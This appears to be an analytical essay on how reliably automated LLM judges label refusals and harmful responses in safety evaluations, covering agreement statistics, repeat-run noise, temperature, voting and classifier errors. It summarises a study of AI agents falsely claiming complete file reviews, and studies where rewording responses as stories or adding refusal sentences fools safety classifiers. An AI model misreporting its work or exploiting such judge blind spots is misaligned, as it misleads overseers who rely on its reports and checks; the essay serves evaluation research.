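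For flips, the coin-toss assumption is the weakest part of the case for AC1. A judge that tossed a fair coin on many responses would call a good share of them compliances, so lopsided verdicts rule out much guessing of that kind, but not a judge that answers "refusal" whenever it is unsure. That seems at least as likely in a language model reading mostly refusals. Gwet's own illustration of the paradox has a similar problem. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118 of them (94.4 per cent), all positive. They score −0.03 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, and 0.94 on AC1. Gwet regards the low score as a failure of the coefficient, since one would expect such raters to be reliable. But if the negatives were the compliances in a safety test, the low score would be a fair warning, because the raters never agreed on one.

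Whether such judges count as unreliable can depend on what their verdicts are for. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers ticking possible defects on an aircraft checklist. Nearly every box should stay empty, and confirming that is part of the job. Similarly, an evaluator who only wants to certify that a model refused could reasonably give credit for agreement on refusals, but one who wants to count flips needs the judges to agree on the exceptions. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting raw agreement and label frequencies beside it.

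Without those frequencies, the prevalence-resistant coefficients can hide frequent disagreement about the less common label. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports PABAK and AC1 in place of kappa because kappa falls sharply on skewed data. For 200 pairs of answers that two people checked for equivalence, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.92. The paper also reports that both people called 183 of the pairs equivalent. They agreed on one of the other 17.

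### Alpha of zero beside 99.89 per cent overlap

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found high agreement alongside low reliability when they tested six judges on safety questions. They collected GPT-4o mini's answers to 300 prompts about advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and to 56 prompts about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. They used Google Translate to translate every answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. They also had GPT-4o mini write ten paraphrases of each advice answer, varying the tone, length and order of the argument while keeping the content. Each judge then answered six yes-or-no questions about every text, including whether it was a refusal and whether it was safe.

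The researchers measured self-consistency by checking whether a judge gave the same verdict on all versions of an answer. On the refusal question, the results were as follows, with alpha first and the percentage of matching verdicts in brackets:

| Judge | Advice, translated | Advice, paraphrased | Violence etc., translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 (99.88) | 0.63 (98.64) | 0.92 (96.24) |
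| GPT-4o mini | undefined (100) | 0.74 (99.01) | 0.91 (96.12) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.16 (99.37) | 0.64 (98.87) | 0.86 (93.70) |
| Command A | 0.00 (99.89) | 0.66 (99.47) | 0.91 (95.97) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 (99.78) | 0.72 (99.32) | 0.99 (99.35) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.00 (99.89) | 0.82 (99.68) | 0.96 (98.36) |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the overlap on translated advice is high because one label dominates, not because the judge is reliable, and that only high overlap together with high alpha shows a consistent judge. They are right that the overlap proves little, because GPT-4o mini gave the same answer every time, and a program that always printed "not a refusal" would also get 100 per cent.

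A low alpha proves just as little here. GPT-4o mini almost never refused the advice prompts, so the judges had almost no refusals to find. Each judge gave 1,800 verdicts, one in each of six languages for each of 300 answers. If a judge says "refusal" once and "not a refusal" the other 1,799 times, the odd verdict disagrees with the five others on the same answer. That is 5 of the 15 possible pairs for that answer, so average disagreement across all answers is (5/15) / 300 = 1/900, and the overlap is 99.89 per cent. The chance that two verdicts drawn from the whole pool differ is 2/1,800, which is also 1/900. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of these two figures, so it is 0. Command A and Gemma have exactly these scores, which one odd verdict in 1,800 is enough to produce.

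Gemini's overlap is practically the same, although its 0.86 suggests much better performance. One stray verdict plus one answer that Gemini called a refusal in all six languages would account for that score, so a single answer may explain the whole gap between 0.00 and 0.86.

The paraphrases gave the judges a more balanced mix of labels. Gemma's alpha rose from 0.00 to 0.82 and Command A's from 0.00 to 0.66, even though both judges' raw overlap fell slightly. If these judges had been unable to recognise refusals, a change of wording should not have raised their alphas. On the prompts about violence, where GPT-4o mini mostly refused or gave standard disclaimers, all six judges had an alpha of 0.86 or higher.

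The translated advice answers contain almost no refusals, so they can't be used to measure the judges' sensitivity, meaning how often they spot a real refusal. They do provide some evidence about how often a judge labels an answer a refusal when it isn't one. Command A gave only one "refusal" verdict in 1,800, which is decent evidence that its false-refusal rate is low on this kind of text.

The reading by Vishnubhotla and colleagues holds up much better on the question of whether an advice answer was safe. When they compared the six judges with each other, overlap on safety was only 74 to 79 per cent, depending on the language, and alpha was slightly below zero everywhere. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice, and the other judges mostly didn't. This is a real disagreement about what "safe" means. Across judges, the refusal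 question again shows overlap above 99 per cent, with alphas from 0.05 in Telugu to 0.60 in Arabic and Hindi. (The French and Farsi results for advice are identical to the last digit on all six questions, which looks like a copying error.)

Some of the inconsistency within a single judge is also real. Gemini called one answer safe in English but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English version lacked them too. A changed verdict can still be correct, because machine translation and paraphrasing can alter what a text conveys. The researchers had no human labels to show when that had happened.

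### The malicious-code prompt bank

Young and Moody (2026) met the same problem in *Code as a Weapon* when labelling prompts instead of responses. They combined eight published sets of requests for testing whether coding models refuse to help with malicious software. Five language models then labelled each of the 6,675 prompts as a request for working code or for knowledge. The researchers measured the models' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Scott's pi to more than two judges.

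On four of the sets, a majority of judges labelled more than 99 per cent of prompts "code". Average agreement on these sets was between 0.850 and 0.989, but kappa was between −0.081 and −0.006. Young and Moody treat these kappas as uninformative and measure reliability by average agreement instead. They note that all four averages are above 0.80, a conventional threshold for strong agreement. An earlier panel had also labelled two of the sets. Both panels labelled every prompt in them "code", so kappa between the panels is undefined despite their perfect agreement.

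Setting kappa aside is reasonable, but the 0.80 threshold can't replace it. RedCode, the set with the lowest agreement, has 160 prompts. The judges were unanimous on 100 of them, and one judge dissented on each of the other 60, so 740 of the 800 votes, or 92.5 per cent, were for "code". Judges voting at random at that rate would agree 86.1 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the real judges, who agreed 85.0 per cent of the time. The agreement figure therefore doesn't show whether the judges can tell code requests from knowledge requests. If all 160 prompts do ask for code, the judges were right in 92.5 per cent of their votes and had no knowledge requests to distinguish.

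CySecBench, another of the eight sets, gives good evidence that the judges are reliable, unlike RedCode, even though its raw agreement is slightly lower, at 0.839. It contains 702 prompts with a majority for "code" and 1,118 with a majority for "knowledge", so random votes would match only about 52 per cent of the time, and kappa is 0.66.

### Error rates by class

A flip calculation needs the judge's sensitivity, s, and its false-refusal rate, f. Even a well-chosen agreement coefficient on well-mixed data provides neither, because it doesn't show which judge is wrong when two disagree. In Larsen's table, Llama labels 940 responses as refusals that Haiku labels as compliances. Kappa is 0.62 whether Haiku is wrong and creates false flips or Llama is wrong and hides real ones.

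The limitation applies to every coefficient. For two judges with the same error rates and only two categories, the verdicts supply two facts: how often each judge reports a refusal, and how often the judges agree. There are three unknowns, because the true refusal rate, p, is also missing. If the judges' errors are independent, kappa works out as

κ = (s − f)² p(1 − p) / (r(1 − r))

where r = f + (s − f)p is the reported refusal rate. Different combinations of s, f and p can give the same r and the same kappa:

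| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate (p) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity (s) | 0.99 | 0.967 |
| False-refusal rate (f) | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Refusals reported by each judge | 95% | 95% |
| Percent agreement | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AC1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| False any-flip rate over 20 responses, on prompts the model always refuses | 18% | 49% |

The two pairs of judges produce the same table of verdicts, so no agreement coefficient can tell them apart. In the first case, each judge misses 59 per cent of compliances, so many real flips go undetected. In the second, each judge catches most compliances but makes nearly half of the steady prompts look unstable. To learn which case applies, an evaluator has to check the judge against responses whose correct labels are known, with enough compliances among them to estimate f.

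## How often does the same judge change its verdict on the same response?

An evaluator can measure how often a judge changes its verdict by sending it the same response several times, without the known labels needed to measure how often it is wrong. Because the text is fixed, any difference between the verdicts is random judge error. This method works only if the service runs the judge each time instead of returning a stored answer.

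Studies report the result in different ways. Suppose a judge reads one response ten times and returns eight refusals and two compliances. One study would count the response as not unanimous. Another would report that 20 per cent of the verdicts differ from the majority. A third would report pairwise disagreement, the share of verdict pairs that differ, which is 36 per cent here. Published "flip rates" can mean either of these percentages. They can be roughly converted when there are only two labels. If a share q of the verdicts on a response differs from the majority, pairwise disagreement is about 2q(1 − q), which always lies between q and 2q.

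### Safety verdicts

The largest set of repeated verdicts on a safety question concerns honesty rather than refusal. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents collections of files to review and checked which files each agent had opened. When an agent had skipped some, a judge (Claude Opus 4.8) read its final report and the list of unopened files, then labeled the report as admitting the gap, failing to mention it, or falsely claiming a complete review.

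The researchers had the judge label each of 774 such reports eight times with identical input. All eight verdicts matched on 705 reports, or 91.1 per cent. A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7 per cent of the time.

The other 2.3 per cent of verdicts were concentrated in relatively few reports. If every verdict had the same 2.3 per cent chance of departing from the majority, about 17 per cent of reports would have received mixed verdicts, nearly twice the 8.9 per cent that did. On those 69 reports, about a quarter of the verdicts departed from the majority. In 43 of the 69, the judge alternated between two labels, failing to mention the gap and falsely claiming a complete review. Merging those labels into "misleading", as the paper does for its main result, leaves about 26 reports with mixed verdicts, or 3.4 per cent of the total.

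None of this changed the paper's averages much. The share of misleading reports was 80.4 per cent in the main results and averaged 81.1 per cent when the researchers repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts at random for each report. Judge noise affects flip rates more. Suppose a refusal judge also departed from its own majority verdict 2.3 per cent of the time, at the same rate for every response. A model that always refuses would then appear to flip on 11 per cent of prompts with five responses each, and on 37 per cent with twenty. Both figures are upper limits, because stray verdicts tend to cluster on certain responses.

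*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) looked at harder cases using aisev, open-source safety-evaluation code from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code calls its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider silently applies its default temperature of 1.0. On items near the line between pass and fail, disagreement over 20 identical runs reached about 50 per cent for the worst item, an almost even split in verdicts.

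Tamba then tried several settings on seven borderline items, including top_k = 1, which forces greedy decoding by allowing only the top-scoring token. One or two of the seven still changed verdict between runs. An evaluation that runs its judge once may therefore pass or fail a borderline response by luck, and developers may use such verdicts to decide whether to deploy a model. Because the seven items were picked for being borderline, they can't show how often an ordinary refusal would get mixed verdicts.

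### Quality comparisons

More studies have measured verdict changes in judges that compare the quality of texts than in refusal judges, and they cover more temperatures and more judges. However, the rates they report are a poor guide to refusal judges, because choosing the better of two good answers is often harder than deciding whether a response is a refusal.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open judges three times each with sampling on. One task was to label a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source article. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. The judges were less consistent on MT-Bench, a benchmark where they pick the better of two chatbot conversations or declare a tie, with alphas from 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the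 same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 per cent of cases. When three verdicts are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs differ, so two Qwen3 runs disagreed on average on at least 25.8 per cent of cases.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer items and many more repeats. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1.0. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. Few pairs were close to this average. GPT-4o mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 pairs, but on each of another 8, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the majority. GPT-4.1 mini had a similar pattern.

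Yagubyan's figures are hard to interpret as random error because the order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so the judge did not always read the same text. A judge that always preferred the first answer would split its verdicts about evenly on every pair, even with no random error. GPT-4o mini tended to favour the first answer, so some of its changes of verdict may be a systematic response to the order.

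Ayyagari tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models, keeping the order fixed and the temperature at zero. Any two of the ten Gemini runs disagreed on an average of 4.9 per cent of comparisons. Among the Claude models, pairwise disagreement ranged from 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stored replies may have lowered these rates.

The next table puts the results on one scale, with some of the conversions necessarily rough.

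| Study | Texts and repeats | Temperature | Reported result | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety verdicts** | | | | |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 reports, 8 times | default | 91.1% unanimous | 3–4% |
| Tamba | borderline items, 20 times | 1.0 | up to about 50% disagreement | about 50% on the worst item |
| **Quality comparisons** | | | | |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen3 on MT-Bench | 761 pairs, 3 times | sampling on | 61.3% unanimous | at least 26% |
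| Yagubyan, both judges | 29 pairs, 50 times | 1.0 | 13.6% depart from majority | 14–24% |
| Yagubyan, GPT-4o mini | 29 pairs, 10 times | 0 | 2.8% depart from majority | 3–5% |
| Yagubyan, GPT-4.1 mini | 29 pairs, 10 times | 0 | 7.9% depart from majority | 8–15% |
| Ayyagari, four judges | thousands of comparisons, 10 times | 0 | 0.13–9.7% of run pairs differ | 0.13–9.7% |

### Why the figures differ so much

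Much of the difference comes from how many borderline texts each study contains. Smyth and colleagues took every report with unopened files, including the obvious cases. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, because a judge can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Tamba's seven items were borderline by definition.

Yagubyan's results show how much this selection matters. An average of 2.9 per cent of verdicts differed from the majority on the 14 easier pairs, and 23.6 per cent on the 15 harder ones. If only one pair in ten had been hard, the same judges would have averaged about 5 per cent instead of 13.6.

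When a judge gave mixed verdicts on a text, its runs disagreed at fairly similar rates in two very different studies. About 40 per cent of run pairs disagreed for Gemini in Ayyagari's data, and 36 to 43 per cent did for the judge of agents' reports. Part of this similarity is built in, because one odd verdict in eight already makes 25 per cent of pairs disagree. An average disagreement rate of a few per cent therefore usually means that the judge is very consistent on most texts and close to random on some.

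The same judge can look consistent or inconsistent depending on what it compares. In a pilot test by Ayyagari, Haiku chose between answers from two closely related Gemini models, and its runs disagreed on 2.9 per cent of items. In the full study, it compared ten models' answers with those of an early version of GPT-4, which would have made many choices easier, and the rate fell to 0.13 per cent. The required format of the verdict also changed between the two tests, so easier choices may not explain all of the fall.

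The number of labels matters because each extra label adds a boundary where a text can be ambiguous. On one of Yagubyan's pairs, 56 per cent of the verdicts differed from the most common one, which was possible only because the judge could also declare a tie. With two labels, at most 50 per cent can differ. Larsen's three labels (refusal, partial compliance and compliance) have two boundaries, so a judge that consistently rules out refusal may still alternate between partial compliance and compliance. Merging those two labels removes these flips but hides how much the model helped.

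### What temperature zero fixes

A language-model judge generates its verdict like any other token. Suppose it gives a borderline response a 60 per cent probability of "refusal" and a 40 per cent probability of "compliance". At temperature 1, two verdicts on this response differ 48 per cent of the time. At 0.3, the probability of "refusal" rises to 79 per cent and the verdicts differ 33 per cent of the time. At zero, the judge should always answer "refusal". If the response is a clear case and one label has a probability of 99 per cent, the verdicts differ only 2 per cent of the time even at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature matters most for borderline responses.

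In experiments, judges changed their verdicts less often at lower temperatures. In Yagubyan's study, the share of verdicts departing from the majority fell from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini, and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that judges in earlier tests gave the same verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70 per cent of the time at 1. Numerical scores also vary less at lower temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 fixed responses for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user), five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0.

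Some instability remains at temperature zero. Rounding differences can still reverse a near-tie between two labels, or between two words in the reasoning that a judge writes before its label. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to this kind of technical variation. That may be right, but GPT-4.1 mini split evenly on one pair at temperature zero, and a consistent preference for the first answer would also produce an even split if the order still varied. Ayyagari's evidence is cleaner because the order was fixed.

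Temperature zero also doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. In the 60/40 example, greedy decoding cuts the error rate from 40 per cent to zero if the response is a refusal, but raises it from 60 to 100 per cent if the response is a compliance, turning a random error into a systematic one. Verdicts can also still flip between different responses to the same prompt, because a slight change in wording could shift the judge's probabilities from 60/40 to 40/60.

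Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the two settings with human labels on the summary task. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries, for which guessing scores 50 per cent:

| Judge | One sampled run, on average | Greedy decoding | Majority of three sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
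| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The paper concludes that turning off sampling (greedy decoding) hurts performance, but the loss is at most 0.7 points compared with a single sampled run, which is too small to matter much. Greedy decoding made the three judges' verdicts repeatable but did not improve the performance of any of them.

Some judge models no longer allow evaluators to change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. The judge that labelled the agents' reports was Opus 4.8, so its 97.7 per cent match with its own majority came at the default temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should also leave the temperature out for its newest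 models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, includes a similar error message for GPT-5 mini, which accepts only a temperature of 1. Evaluators who use one of these models as a judge have to accept the variation or average over repeated verdicts.

### How much majority voting helps

The usual way to average is to have the judge read the response an odd number of times and take the most common verdict. With two labels, a vote of three is wrong if the judge errs on exactly two readings or on all three. If it errs with probability e on each reading, independently, then

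error after three votes = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 0.2 this is 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104, so three votes cut the error rate from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent, and five votes cut it to about 6 per cent.

| Judge's error rate on the text | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
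| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |

Majority voting needs few votes to become reliable on responses the judge usually gets right, and many on those it gets right only slightly more than half the time. Extra votes don't improve accuracy when the judge is right exactly half the time, and they make the wrong verdict more likely when it is wrong more often than right.

How much voting reduces false flips therefore depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a model always refuses and the judge's average error rate is 2 per cent. With twenty responses per prompt, 33 per cent of prompts will appear to flip. If the judge is equally likely to err on every response, taking the majority of three votes on each cuts the false flips to about 2 per cent of prompts. But suppose that 5 per cent of responses, scattered at random across the prompts, are borderline, and the judge errs on those 40 per cent of the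 time and never on the rest. The average error rate is still 2 per cent, but three votes reduce the false flips only from 33 to 30 per cent. The repeated-judging studies suggest that real random error is closer to the second case, because most texts get unanimous verdicts and a minority get very mixed ones.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three sampled runs beat a single run by a modest 1.2 to 2.5 points. Qwen3's balanced accuracy was still only 80.6 per cent, so voting left most of its disagreement with the human labels in place.

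Yagubyan estimated how many votes a judge needs by repeatedly sampling smaller sets from the 50 verdicts on each pair. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6 per cent of draws. Reaching 90 per cent agreement took 3 votes and 95 per cent took 11, averaged over both judges. The easier pairs needed only 3 votes to reach 95 per cent, but 50 were not enough for the harder ones.

The reference verdict in this calculation was the judge's own majority over 50 trials, not a human label. Eleven votes are therefore enough to recover these judges' usual verdicts on these pairs, but those verdicts may be wrong. The pairs were also chosen for being close, so a refusal benchmark with mostly blunt refusals would probably need fewer votes on average.

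Yagubyan recommends at least ten trials at temperature zero, citing the 11-vote result. But that result was based on 50 verdicts sampled at temperature 1.0, and at temperature zero most of the extra votes would repeat the first. Sampling verdicts at a nonzero temperature and voting on them seems a better use of the same number of trials, and it did better than greedy decoding for all three of Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges.

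Eleven votes on every response would also be expensive, since Larsen's 70,080 responses would need about 771,000 judge calls. Yagubyan suggests a short first round for every item, then more votes for those that prove ambiguous. The first round can't be too short, because a judge with a 40 per cent error rate on a response will return three matching verdicts 28 per cent of the time and five matching verdicts 9 per cent of the time.

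## How often are automated judges wrong in a consistent way?

Repeated votes can't fix systematic judge error, such as always labeling one style of refusal as compliance. A judge with that fault can give the same response the same label every time and still record flips for a model that always refuses, if only some of the refusals are in that style.

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests of apologetic wording, the judge Mistral 8x7B changed none of its verdicts between runs. It still rated texts with an added apology as safer by a net 40 percentage points, when the right answer was always a tie.

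*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found that the more repeatable of two judges was also the less accurate. Nine people and two small open models scored the quality of 300 GPT-2 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3 per cent of answers, compared with 92.3 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B. But Llama's scores were 27.7 points from the human average, and Qwen's were 18.6 points away. Most of Llama's error came from scoring answers too high, by 23 points on average. These results show that repeatability is a poor basis for choosing a judge, though a study of two judges can't show that repeatable judges are generally worse.

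### Keyword rules

A keyword rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, so all of its errors are systematic. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 31 refusal phrases from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models and settled on 94 refusals and 106 compliances. The list missed 41 of the refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. The paper also tested two other judges, GPT-4o with written instructions and a small model that other researchers had trained on human refusal labels.

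| Judge | Refusals missed (of 94) | Compliances called refusals (of 106) | Sensitivity (s) | False-refusal rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 41 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Trained refusal judge | 7 | 13 | 0.93 | 0.12 |

These misses create flips only when a model mixes direct and indirect wording on the same prompt. A sample with about six responses per model can't show how often that happened.

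The same kind of rule can do much better on other models' responses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0 per cent of responses to XSTest, a set of prompts used to check whether models refuse harmless requests. The HarmBench list agreed with people on 77.5 per cent of responses in the test by Quan and colleagues.

Keyword rules can also flag responses that aren't refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 flagged responses, which confirmed 63 as refusals. All 54 responses that opened with a refusal phrase were refusals, but 4 of the 13 with the phrase later in the text were substantive answers. Treating different apostrophe characters as the same also made the rule flag one more response. The check covered only flagged responses, so it didn't measure how many refusals the rule missed.

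### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, while a prompted judge is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. Either can detect refusals much better than a keyword list. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compares seven refusal detectors with human labels on 2,250 XSTest responses. The best detector, the classifier GuardReasoner-8B, had a sensitivity of 0.959 and a false-refusal rate of 0.058.

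Even if a model always refuses, a judge with that sensitivity could make up to about 19 per cent of prompts appear to flip between refusal and compliance when each prompt has five responses, and up to 57 per cent when each has twenty.

A classifier can also be accurate on a different question from the one the evaluator is asking. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) reports that two classifiers built to detect unsafe content reached only 37 and 41 per cent agreement with people about refusal. Classifiers trained on refusal labels exceeded 80 per cent. (These look like kappas, since the paper rates them on kappa's scale.)

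Judging whether a response is a refusal is often easier than judging whether it is unsafe. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges agreed about refusal on 97.9 per cent of 2,376 Gemini responses, and their disagreements split almost evenly, 25 one way and 24 the other. They differed far more about safety. One judge marked 152 responses as unsafe, while the other marked 147 of those and 266 more. Replacing the first judge with the second raised the unsafe-compliance rate from 6.4 to 17.4 per cent. The results of a study that counts flips between "safe" and "unsafe" may therefore depend much more on the judge than those of a study that counts flips between refusal and compliance.

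The choice of judge made an even larger difference in a test by Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*. It used 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each with labels from three people. Gao ran HarmBench's own classifier and three small prompted models. The classifier had a precision of 0.835, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were correct, and a recall of 0.974, the share of harmful responses it found. The prompted judges had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Those rates imply the following counts:

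| Judge | Harmful responses found (of 270) | Harmless responses flagged (of 326) | Share of all responses called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5 mini, prompted | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 16 | 2 | 3% |

People called 45 per cent of the responses harmful. The classifier's false alarms would create apparent flips in a model that never gives harmful answers, while the Qwen judges would miss most real flips. If a model gave a harmful answer half the time and the judge's errors were independent, true pairwise disagreement would be 50 per cent, but the disagreement measured with Qwen2.5 3B would be about 6 per cent.

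Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over prompted judges, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The prompted judges were small models, Gao did not tune their instructions, and HarmBench's developers had built the test set to validate their own classifier. In the test by Quan and colleagues, prompted GPT-4o made 12 errors on 200 responses, while the trained refusal judge made 20.

Better instructions may not correct a prompted judge's consistent errors. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found that they mostly applied their own standard of what is unsafe even when the instructions defined it differently. Judges may likewise fail to apply an evaluator's careful definition of partial compliance. Yet they can be very sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. In *How Sensitive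 Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) found that rewording one judge's instructions moved a model's harmful-response rate by up to 24.2 points.

A judge's errors can also be correlated when it labels several responses in one call. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, a prompted DeepSeek model read all ten responses to a prompt together. The paper warns that one misunderstanding of the request could therefore affect all ten verdicts.

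### Accuracy on contested responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the lowest accuracy figures. Schwinn and colleagues gave four open models 100 requests from HarmBench, both in plain form and with attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. People rated 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. They then tested four safety judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

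The judges did little better than that. One was right 54 per cent of the time and another 59 per cent. Changing the threshold for labelling a response harmful didn't solve the problem. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge, one of the judges, scored a harmful response above a harmless one only 48 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had made the request.

HarmBench's classifier was one of the four judges. Its accuracy on plain requests was as low as 45 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, although it was right on 90 per cent of Gao's responses. Much of this gap probably comes from the sample, since people labelled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed the blunt refusals that judges usually get right. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample, so judges with similar weaknesses were likely to do badly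 on it. The sample also excludes any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't be used to estimate how often harmful responses go undetected.

By the paper's counts, StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 responses, of which people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. Nearly four in five flags were therefore false alarms, though the paper swaps the percentages, printing 78 per cent beside the harmful count and 22 per cent beside the harmless one. A judge with a low error rate can produce this high a share of false alarms if harmful responses are rare. For example, if 50 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a judge that catches them all and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will flag 249 responses, 199 of them harmless.

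The near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to contested responses. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's responses are easy, and a judge labels 99.5 per cent of those correctly and 55 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 97 per cent. But a few misread contested responses can make many steady prompts appear to flip.

### Errors caused by style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing only a response's style could change a judge's verdict. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the original ones for at least 99 per cent of the rewritten texts. They then ran four safety classifiers at temperature zero.

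| Classifier | Harmful responses missed, original (of 50) | As a list | As news | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The HarmBench classifier must have changed its verdict on at least 12 of the 50 harmful responses when they were rewritten as stories. LlamaGuard 3 moved slightly the other way, flagging 9 of 50 harmless responses instead of 6. The smaller changes could be due to chance. Ordinary resampling should change fewer verdicts, because the rewriting was deliberate and a model answering the same question twice will rarely switch from an essay to a story.

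Apologies are a more realistic problem because models often use them when refusing. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two models and added an apology to all of one model's answers, which shifted that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, depending on the judge. Checking a judge against human labels can miss this error. If most safe responses in the labelled set open with an apology, a judge that responds mainly to apologies will agree well with people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily more resistant to such wording.

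Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses that the judges had labelled correctly, leaving the rest unchanged. The three prompted judges reversed 39, 83 and 88 per cent of their verdicts, though the highest figure comes from only 16 responses. The HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4 per cent. These reversals are errors if the question is whether the response gives harmful help. But *Which Words a Model Fears* counts any response with an explicit refusal statement as a refusal, even when the requested content follows.

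### When a difference in stability is a difference in style

Suppose several models refuse every request, and a keyword rule labels direct refusals correctly but labels all indirect ones as compliance. The models differ only in how often they refuse indirectly, and whether one response is indirect doesn't depend on the others.

| Refusals with indirect wording | Reported refusal rate | Any-flip rate, 5 responses | Pairwise disagreement |
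|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 41% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four models behave identically, but an evaluator would rank two of them as perfectly stable and one as almost completely erratic. The ranking reflects how uniform each model's wording is. A model could also move between these rows if a higher temperature or a new release changed its wording.

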